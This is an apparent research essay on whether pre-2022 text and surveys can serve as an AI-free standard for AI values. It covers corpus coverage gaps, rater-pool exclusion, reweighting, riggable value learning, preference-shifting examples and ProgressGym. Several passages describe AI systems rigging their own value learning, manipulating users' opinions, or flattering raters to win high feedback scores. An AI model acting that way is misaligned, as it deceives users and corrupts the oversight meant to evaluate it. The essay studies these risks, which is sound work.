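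In 2022, 80–90% of people in Europe and the Americas were online, but only 40% in Africa and 36% in the least developed countries. A web corpus from that time therefore contains little direct evidence of what most Africans thought. Even people who were online may have written only private messages, which web crawls don't collect.

Children are also missing from pre-AI data. A corpus that ends in 2021 would contain plenty of writing about them by parents and teachers, but little that they wrote themselves. Old surveys don't fill this gap, since the World Values Survey samples adults. In 2036, the people missing for this reason will include everyone under 32, because they were minors or not yet born in 2021.

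### Who could publish in earlier centuries

The Polish corpus *Wieszcz-XIX* has unusually detailed records of its sources. Periodical issues make up 94% of its scanned documents, and nearly four fifths of its text comes from a single digital library in Kraków. About 62% of the scanned documents appeared in Austria-Hungary and 23% in the Russian Empire, although more Poles lived under Russian rule. The corpus lacks the press collection of Poland's National Library because the library's server required a login in summer 2026, when the corpus was being assembled. The texts were free to download by November.

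Some groups appear in such a corpus mainly in other people's descriptions. When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", the 107-million-parameter Polish model produced a hostile stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model's response to the same prompt resembled a population report, with made-up and contradictory numbers. Many Jews in the region wrote in Yiddish or Hebrew, so a Polish-language corpus leaves out much of what they wrote about themselves.

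Those outputs came from a prompt that named the topic. With neutral prompts, the larger model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 12% of 2,577 continuations. The researcher read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. That implies that about 1% of all continuations were prejudiced, although the true figure could be a few times higher or lower.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a Classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books judged to predate 1840. Official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scriptures dominate the collection. Most of the candidate books had no reliable date, so Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date them using their titles, categories, lengths and opening lines. Claude could not date 825 of them, and excluding these biased the corpus against poorly documented kinds of writing.

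The resulting model knows a lot about the educated elite. Educated men traditionally had a second name, called a courtesy name, which their biographies recorded. Given four options, the model picked the right courtesy name 82% of the time for people who died before 1800, compared with 73% for a modern model seven times its size. Nobody could build a similar test for the farmers of the period, because few of them had biographies.

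The corpus also has poor coverage of the years just before its cutoff. Liu measured what share of the six-character sequences in later historians' annals also occur in the training text. The share was 17% for events up to 1820 but only 10% for the 1830s, partly because officials did not compile the court records of 1821–1850 until 1856. A corpus that stops in 2021 would have a similar gap, since many memoirs, studies and official inquiries about the pandemic came later.

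### Languages

English accounts for a little under half of the pages in Common Crawl. Hindi, which about 600 million people speak, accounts for roughly 0.2%. The large library collections contain even less Hindi. The table shows each language's share of tokens in the Harvard collection (Cargnelutti and colleagues) and Common Corpus (Langlais and colleagues).

| Language | Harvard collection | Common Corpus |
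|---|---|---|
| English | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| French | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| German | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| Latin | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Chinese | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Arabic | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Hindi | Not among the 30 languages with the most volumes | 0.02% |

Common Corpus has 78 times as much Latin as Hindi. It also has nearly eight times as much Maltese as Hindi, presumably because the EU publishes its laws in Maltese, which has about half a million speakers. Langlais and colleagues took their historical texts only from institutions in the United States and the EU, so the small amount of Hindi reflects the choice of institutions more than how much Hindi speakers have written.

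Counts for small languages can be misleading too. Software detected 379 languages in the Harvard collection and labeled 652 million tokens as Interlingua, an artificial language published in 1951. Only about 1% of the volumes have a known date after 1950, so nearly all of that text must be in other languages. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that automatic detection is never fully accurate.

Common Corpus contains 1.1 billion tokens of Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, in 6.1 million documents. Most of these are probably articles from the Cebuano Wikipedia, where a program called Lsjbot used databases to generate millions of short entries in the 2010s. A 2021 cutoff would not exclude these entries, although they contain almost nothing about what Cebuano speakers value.

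### Questions that few people had faced

A model trained on old text can give a fluent answer about something that text never mentions. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the larger Polish model gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if the union were a dynastic one. A model with a 2021 cutoff might answer a new moral question the same way, by following the nearest precedent, without a wrong date to reveal the mistake.

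For example, text from before 2022 offers conflicting precedents for whether a best man may have a chatbot write his wedding speech without telling anyone. It covers speechwriters, whose clients rarely credit them, and companies that sell essays to students, a practice most people consider cheating. A model could infer that secrecy is normal or dishonest, depending on which precedent it follows. Neither precedent comes from a world where every guest also has a free ghostwriter, and people may now care more about whether the speaker wrote the words.

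The public had also not formed a view before 2022 on whether a widow should keep talking to a chatbot that imitates her late husband, because few people had built such chatbots. A model would probably approve if it compared the chatbot to a box of old letters, but would probably advise her to stop if it compared the chatbot to a medium who charges for messages from the dead. A model trained on a corpus from 1913 might be more likely to make the second comparison, because séances were popular then.

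### Who can join a verified pool

New human judgments can cover these questions, but the checks that keep AI out of a rater pool also exclude people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so a passport check would exclude them. ITU reports that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, but many of those phones are probably too old to run an identity app. Requiring fluent English excludes most of the world's population.

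Supervised sessions take up participants' time and use their data. An hour of video uses very roughly a gigabyte, while the average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries carries 3.4 gigabytes a month. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, compared with 1.2% worldwide. A developer could pay for the data or rent a room with a good connection, but people with small children or long journeys would still be less likely to take part.

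These requirements tend to exclude the same people. If 32% of a country's population is online, half can read English and two thirds have identity papers, multiplying the three shares gives about 11%. The true share is probably higher, because someone who meets one requirement, such as an urban graduate, is likely to meet the others. But this overlap also makes the people who qualify more alike than the percentages suggest.

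The two billion people who are still offline have probably had the least direct contact with AI, so they would be ideal participants for a developer who wants judgments free of AI influence. Online rater pools cannot include them, but face-to-face surveys can, which is a strong reason to use surveys as anchors alongside text.

### What deliberate recruitment achieves

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released PRISM, a preference dataset covering about 1,500 people from 75 countries, in 2024. The participants talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose and rated the answers. They also completed a survey about their backgrounds and what they want from AI, so developers can see who holds which preference. PRISM is a large improvement on the early pools of 30 to 40 raters.

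But 1,500 people across 75 countries is an average of only 20 per country. Even a random sample of 20 can estimate a percentage only to within about 22 points. Most countries have fewer than 20, because PRISM includes larger samples designed to represent the populations of the United States and Britain. The participants came from Prolific and the conversations were in English, so a participant from Mexico, for example, is someone who speaks English and does paid studies online. PRISM also dates from after ChatGPT's release, so it is not an anchor free of AI influence.

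Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, Brazil, India, France and Italy. It is multilingual and has far more data per country than PRISM, but it doesn't include any African countries. A developer with a fixed budget has to trade off the number of countries covered against the amount of data from each.

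### Why reweighting fails for the smallest groups

The usual correction for an unbalanced sample is reweighting, which counts each member of an underrepresented group more than once. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 2 of 1,000 raters. Each of those two raters then needs a weight of 100, and everyone else needs about 0.8. If one of the two changes an answer, the estimate for the whole population moves by ten percentage points.

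Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size,

n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision.

| Group members among 1,000 raters | Weight of each member | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 900 |
| 20 | 10 | 377 |
| 2 | 100 | 48 |
| 0 | No weight works | None |

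Reweighting loses little precision when a sample of 1,000 raters includes 100 members of the group. If it includes only two, the reweighted sample gives about as much information as 48 raters would. If it includes none, reweighting can't correct for their absence, because there are no ratings from the group to weight.

Reweighting also assumes that the members who took part resemble those who didn't. If the two raters are the only people in their district with passports and good English, a weight of 100 counts their views as those of neighbours who may disagree. Adding more raters with the same advantages would make the estimate look more precise without correcting this bias.

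Developers can reweight a corpus by repeating some texts and reducing the share of others. Liu repeated the oldest Chinese texts up to 2.5 times and halved the share of the religious canons. A developer would have to repeat the 211,000 Hindi documents in Common Corpus more than 300 times to make Hindi's share of the corpus match its speakers' share of the world's population. Repetition can help a model learn a language. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a second pass over the whole corpus improved the models' predictions about half as much as moving up to the next larger model did. But repeating documents doesn't add opinions that are missing from them.

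### Collecting the missing views

A developer who wants the views of a missing group usually has to ask its members. If a face-to-face interview costs $50, including the interviewer's travel, 1,000 interviews would cost $50,000, a small sum for a large AI company. That would be enough to estimate the percentage who hold a given view to within about three points. The answers could not show what the group thought before 2022, but AI influence should be low among people who are offline.

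Oral records can sometimes supply older views. In the 1930s, the US Federal Writers' Project collected more than 2,300 accounts from people who had been enslaved, most of whom had never had the chance to publish. Most of the interviewers were white, which in the segregated South probably affected what people told them. The interviewers also decided how to write the answers down. Audio recordings preserve the speaker's own words, but a developer who transcribes them with a speech model should check samples by ear, because the model may replace an unclear phrase with a more common one.

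Some communities control access to their own archives. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, licenses its language data on terms meant to keep control and benefits with Māori people. A developer would have to negotiate for access to such an archive and might be refused. The gap in the anchor would then reflect the community's choice, and scraping copies of the material from elsewhere would override that choice. An archive's managers may also select material that represents the community's leaders better than its dissenters.

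### Recent web data also leaves people out

Moving the cutoff to 2026 would fill only part of the gap. In low-income countries, 32% of people are online, and in rural areas worldwide, 63% are. Women's share of internet users has hardly changed. If there are equal numbers of men and women, ITU's percentages imply that it was 47.7% in 2022 and 48.4% in 2026.

Recent pages also contain much more AI text, and detectors miss more of it in languages other than English. Even after filtering, a collection from 2026 could therefore contain the most AI text in the languages of people who have only just come online.

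Pre-AI data and verified-human data are both skewed samples, and the better one may differ from country to country. A developer could test this by training a small model on each and comparing the models' predictions with the results of a new face-to-face survey. In a country where most people were online by 2021, the pre-AI data might do as well as the verified-human data. Where most people came online later, both models may predict the survey results poorly, in which case the survey itself would be the better anchor.

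## Why privilege pre-AI values, and how could the reference be updated?

Pre-AI data are out of date on some questions and leave many people out, so a developer needs a reason to prefer them to a new survey. The argument for them has four steps:

1. Nobody should judge a system by a standard that the system has altered.
2. AI systems alter people's standards.
3. So the standard for AI systems should come from data that they could not have affected.
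4. Writing, surveys and moral judgments from before ChatGPT are the largest body of such data.

The feedback loop described in the first section could let a model change the standard it is judged against, and so score well whatever it does. Experiments so far show that chatbots can shift people's values, though often only briefly. Even a small effect matters, because a developer can't measure it using only data it has already changed.

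The final step is less secure because an AI system can't affect what people would think today if nobody had built it, just as it can't affect what people thought before it existed. Researchers were trying to define an AI's goals with such hypotheticals long before ChatGPT.

### Indirect normativity

Indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means describing a process that would determine an AI's values instead of listing the values. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes a precise goal of this kind. Christiano, an alignment researcher, did not consider it an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

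The proposal starts from a mathematical description of one person's brain and places that person in a hypothetical simulated world with an unlimited computer. The person can think for as long as they like and simulate other people to help. Whatever they finally decide on becomes the AI's goal. The AI only needs to reason about what the simulation would probably produce, not run it.

Letting a hypothetical person set an AI's goal only works if the AI can't influence that person. In the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant therefore argued that the person's simulated world should take no input from the AI. A frozen corpus is protected in the same way, but it draws on real people from the past instead of a hypothetical person.

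Another participant objected that a description of a present-day brain would become obsolete as people changed. Christiano replied that the brain was only a starting point, because the person it described could simulate the kinds of minds people later become. A frozen corpus contains no one who could do this, so the objection is more serious for pre-AI data than for Christiano's proposal.

### Learning that an AI cannot steer

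An agent that learns its values from people may have a motive to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes when this problem arises and presents a design for an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants a high reward will ask the mother. They call this learning process riggable, because the learner can push it towards the values that are easiest to satisfy. If the parents always agree, it makes no difference whom the child asks. The process is then uninfluenceable, meaning that the right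 answer depends only on facts about the world, which the child can discover but not change.

The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it treated each career as half right, so it went straight for the banker's money and expected a score of 4.9. It scored −0.1 when judged as a doctor. A second agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, scored 0.9.

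A thought experiment in the same paper, about a note in an envelope, helps to compare the possible standards for AI values.

| Instruction to the AI | Can the AI change the answer? | Equivalent for human values |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the note that was in the envelope an hour ago | No | Surveys and text from before 2022 |
| Follow the note that will be there in an hour | Yes, by writing the note itself | A new survey every year |
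| Follow the note that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched you on | No | What people would think today without AI |

The last instruction would be ideal because the answer would be current and free of AI influence. But nobody can observe that answer directly, so developers could only estimate it.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Any way of updating an anchor could therefore also let AI influence it. A reply in *What is paul-boxing?*, apparently by Christiano, favours indirect instructions, such as asking people what they want at the time. That keeps the values current, but by then the AI may have affected their answer, unless the asking is hypothetical.

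### Initial, current and final preferences

Carroll and colleagues study the same problem for people whose preferences change. In their example from the first section, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until a system converts him. Suppose the system can either show him such content three times or leave him alone, which scores 0. Its best choice depends on whether the options are scored by Bob's preferences before or after his conversion.

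| Whose judgment counts | Score for showing the content three times | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Converts him |

If Bob's final opinion is the one that counts, an AI can gain by changing it, even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human feedback similar to this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore earn a high score.

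Following the initial preferences, the closest equivalent of a pre-AI anchor, can also go wrong, although the table seems to favour them. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he won't try unless his AI assistant encourages him. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it, with a score of −10 at every step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows the ambition he started with.

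A fixed standard removes a system's reward for making people easier to please, but the system may still change them while pursuing something they once wanted. A developer who uses a pre-AI anchor should therefore also ask current users whether they are satisfied, even though AI may have influenced their answers.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found that each one either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. One resembles the last envelope, since it evaluates a system using the preferences people would have developed without that system. This lets values change over time, but it does not count as a benefit any improvement an AI helps people make to the views they would have reached alone. It can also still allow an AI to push Derek into poetry. Under another standard, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person, before and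 after any change, finds it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing.

### Was opinion independent before 2022?

Treating the opinions of 2021 as a clean standard may seem arbitrary, because advertisers, political campaigns, schools and government "nudge units" were changing people's minds long before chatbots. Recommendation algorithms, which are AI systems themselves, had also selected much of what people saw online for years. A commenter in the online discussion *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* adds that moral views seem to depend heavily on people's surroundings and on how they compete for status.

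However, the argument requires only that the system under test did not affect the opinions it is compared with. Those opinions can contain some errors and still reveal problems in the system, just as an answer key with a few mistakes can still expose a cheat who didn't write it.

Language models may also influence people differently from recommendation algorithms. Qiu and colleagues point out that recommenders tailor content to each user, while developers mostly train a language model on feedback from all its users together. A recommender might therefore divide people into many small echo chambers, while a language model could draw a whole population towards one view. Personalised chatbots would weaken this contrast. Some randomised trials of recommenders found echo chambers, but other studies found the opposite, and reviews have not settled the question.

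The right cutoff date depends on the system being tested. To test a recommendation algorithm, a developer would need opinions recorded before such algorithms were common, perhaps before 2010. An old survey also can't reveal errors that it shares with the model. Language models learned from decades of text that included propaganda and advertising, and the people who answered the survey had read much of the same material, so the model and the survey could agree and both be wrong.

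### Learning or manipulation?

Suppose a man who has never thought about how farmers keep hens asks a chatbot, gets accurate answers and starts to care about the subject. His new concern is a distortion if we judge it by his old values, but most people would call it learning. Carroll and colleagues imagine a similar problem with a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences. It might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

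A formula can't separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. If the system persuaded Bob to take up running, rather than to believe conspiracy theories, his scores could be the same, with −100 for the first run and 100 for each later one. Many people would then want the system to persuade him.

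Someone who favours a fixed standard can reply that the standard only has to detect a change, and people can then decide whether to accept that change. Detection is still valuable because a company has an interest in believing that its product teaches people rather than manipulating them.

Independent researchers could test this by giving other people the same facts about hens in a printed article by a human author. If readers change their minds about as much as the chatbot's users, and still hold the new view a month later, the facts probably caused the change. If only the chatbot's users change their minds, the cause may be flattery, repetition or trust in the chatbot. But the test can't identify a bad argument that is just as persuasive in print.

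### A veto for the past

A model fixed to the values of a slaveholding society in 1800 would have kept defending slavery. Qiu and colleagues' *ProgressGym* cites the abolition of slavery as an example of the moral progress that has historically kept societies from locking in their values. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* similarly asks whether anyone who gave an AI a quick definition of "liberal democratic values" would want to be stuck with it a million years later.

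In a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their values as a result. On this view, locking in current values would be much worse than this.

One reply is that constant updating also gives a veto to whoever has the most influence over current opinion, which in ten years could be the companies that make the most popular chatbots. An anchor also restricts only the model, so the public can still argue, vote and change the law. This is less reassuring if people rely on the model so much that its old values slow changes in their own.

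Letting reflective AI systems decide doesn't avoid the original problem either. If an AI revises its values through its own reasoning, people need a standard outside that reasoning to judge whether the new values are better or just different.

A standard that could never change would be hard to defend, because AI systems in 2050 would still be tested only against the opinions of 2021. A more reasonable rule would keep the pre-AI values until somebody gives a good reason to replace them, one that people can check without relying on AI. This would delay moral change but not prevent it.

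### Dated snapshots with written reasons

A developer could follow this rule by keeping the 2021 anchor permanently and adding a new snapshot every few years. Where opinion had changed, reviewers would keep the old position or accept the new one and publish their reason. Later reviewers could reverse a mistake because the earlier snapshots would still be available.

Suppose support for assisted dying has risen by 12 points by 2030. The reviewers might accept the change because several more countries had legalised the practice and their official records, which readers could check, showed little of the abuse opponents had feared. If the reviewers could say only that opinion had moved, they would keep the old position.

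AI influence could return through the new survey answers and through the reasons given for a change. A reviewer may have picked up an argument from a chatbot, and a capable model can write a plausible justification for almost any change. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically retraining a system may not undo lock-in, because people the system has already changed may say they want to stay as they are.

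The developer could require people to write the reasons for each proposed revision and base them on evidence such as court records or official statistics. Reviewers should compare each proposal with both the 2021 anchor and the latest snapshot, because ten revisions of three points each could move the standard by 30 points without any of them looking large.

### Panels of people who use little AI

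Another way to update an anchor is to interview people who rarely use AI. Interviewers would meet them in person, read out human-written questions, and record the answers without a speech model. The participants could also discuss new arguments with each other before answering, so they could learn from the arguments without using a chatbot.

People who rarely use AI are unlikely to be typical. In rich countries, they are probably older on average, and some avoid AI because of strong views about technology. The group may also shrink quickly. If 40% of adults rarely use AI now and a fifth of the remaining group takes it up each year, only 13% of adults will be left after five years, and their views may be increasingly unusual.

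This method removes most direct contact with AI but not indirect contact. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still read AI-written articles, hear a speech that a model drafted, or take advice from a relative who uses chatbots every day. If AI has influenced a whole community, the views of people there who don't use it have probably changed too.

### Comparing users with non-users

Researchers can estimate how much AI has changed people's views by comparing daily users with people who don't use AI. They would need to re-interview people who answered the same questions in 2021, because nobody knew then who would become a daily user. In an invented example, half of the people surveyed became daily users and the other half never used AI.

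| | Agreed in 2021 | Agree in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Non-users | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Everyone | 60% | 68% | 8 points |

If the daily users would have changed by 4 points without AI, as the non-users did, then AI accounts for the other 8 points of their change. The developer would then update the anchor from 60% to 64%, rather than to 68%. The 64% figure estimates what the level would have been without AI.

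The estimate fails if the two groups would have changed at different rates even without AI. Daily users may be younger, for example, and young people's views may have been changing faster for other reasons. A randomised trial would be more reliable. Researchers could pay a random half of a group of daily users to give up AI for six months, then compare the two halves. This would measure the effect of six months without AI, but the break might not undo changes AI had already caused.

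AI influence gets back into the anchor through the non-users' change. Suppose 2 of their 4 points of change came from AI, through friends and the news. The updated anchor would then include 2 points of AI influence, and the estimated effect on daily users would be 8 points instead of the true 10. The error would grow as AI spread, because non-users would have more indirect contact with it.

### Extrapolating from nine centuries of text

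A developer could avoid new human data by learning how values changed in the past and projecting the pattern forward. ProgressGym, released in 2024, is a set of data, models and tests that is an attempt to make this possible. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. They fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on the text from each of nine centuries, which produced 18 models to stand in for people of those periods.

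To compare values, the researchers put 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews to each model and summarised the answers as 19 numbers. ProgressGym uses these numbers to score an AI on three tasks:

- **Following.** The AI receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match them.
- **Predicting.** The AI receives the same information but scores more for being close to the values of later centuries.
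- **Co-evolving.** The AI also influences the people, because the researchers train each century's stand-in on the AI's answers. The score depends on how close the stand-ins then are to the values of real history, with more weight on later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues tested three methods. The simplest trains the AI on the latest century's preferences. First-order extrapolation continues the recent trend in a straight line, while second-order extrapolation also allows for the trend speeding up or slowing down. If support for some view went from 10% to 20% to 35%, first-order extrapolation from the last two figures would give 50%, and second-order extrapolation would give 55%.

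The researchers combined each method with both RLHF and DPO, in up to two versions. The table shows the better result where there were two. Higher scores are better, but scores on different tasks are not comparable.

| Method | Following: RLHF | Following: DPO | Predicting: RLHF | Predicting: DPO | Co-evolving: RLHF | Co-evolving: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest preferences | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
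| First-order extrapolation | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | Failed | 36.5 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | Failed | 39.0 |

The simplest method, which makes no forecast, gave the best predictions. Second-order extrapolation had the highest score for co-evolving, but its lead over the simplest method was tiny. With RLHF, both kinds of extrapolation damaged the AI so badly on this task that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive, and they found that their historical models had limited ability to reflect real trends in values.

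Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but two of their three tasks give higher scores for closeness to later centuries. Later values are not always better. Support for eugenics grew in many countries in the early twentieth century, and a straight-line forecast from 1920 would have predicted further growth. Century-long steps are also too long for updating an anchor from 2021, and the Gallup polls on same-sex marriage show that a steady trend can reverse within a few years.

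Extrapolation needs no new human answers, so AI can't influence the reference through recent changes in people's opinions. In ProgressGym, however, AI influence entered through the models and data used to build it. Its historical models started from Llama 3, which had been trained on modern web text before any thirteenth-century text. GPT-4 selected the conversations used to train the historical models to follow instructions, and some of these came from the machine-generated Alpaca dataset. Vintage models such as talkie and TypewriterLM could serve as historical models without modern pretraining, but they cover only a few periods, and AI models were also used in their post-training.

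*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a 2025 follow-up by ProgressGym's lead author, studies the feedback loop itself rather than ways to prevent it. Besides the mathematical model and the WildChat analysis, it includes a simulation in which 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each played a person with an opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Another copy played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. Opinions on the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two camps and had almost completely converged after 200 rounds.

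Real people might not converge like this, since the same model simulated every person and was told how far to trust the authority. But researchers could use the set-up to compare methods of updating. They could have the authority learn from a fixed first survey, from every new round, or only from people who had never consulted it, and see which method preserved the most disagreement.
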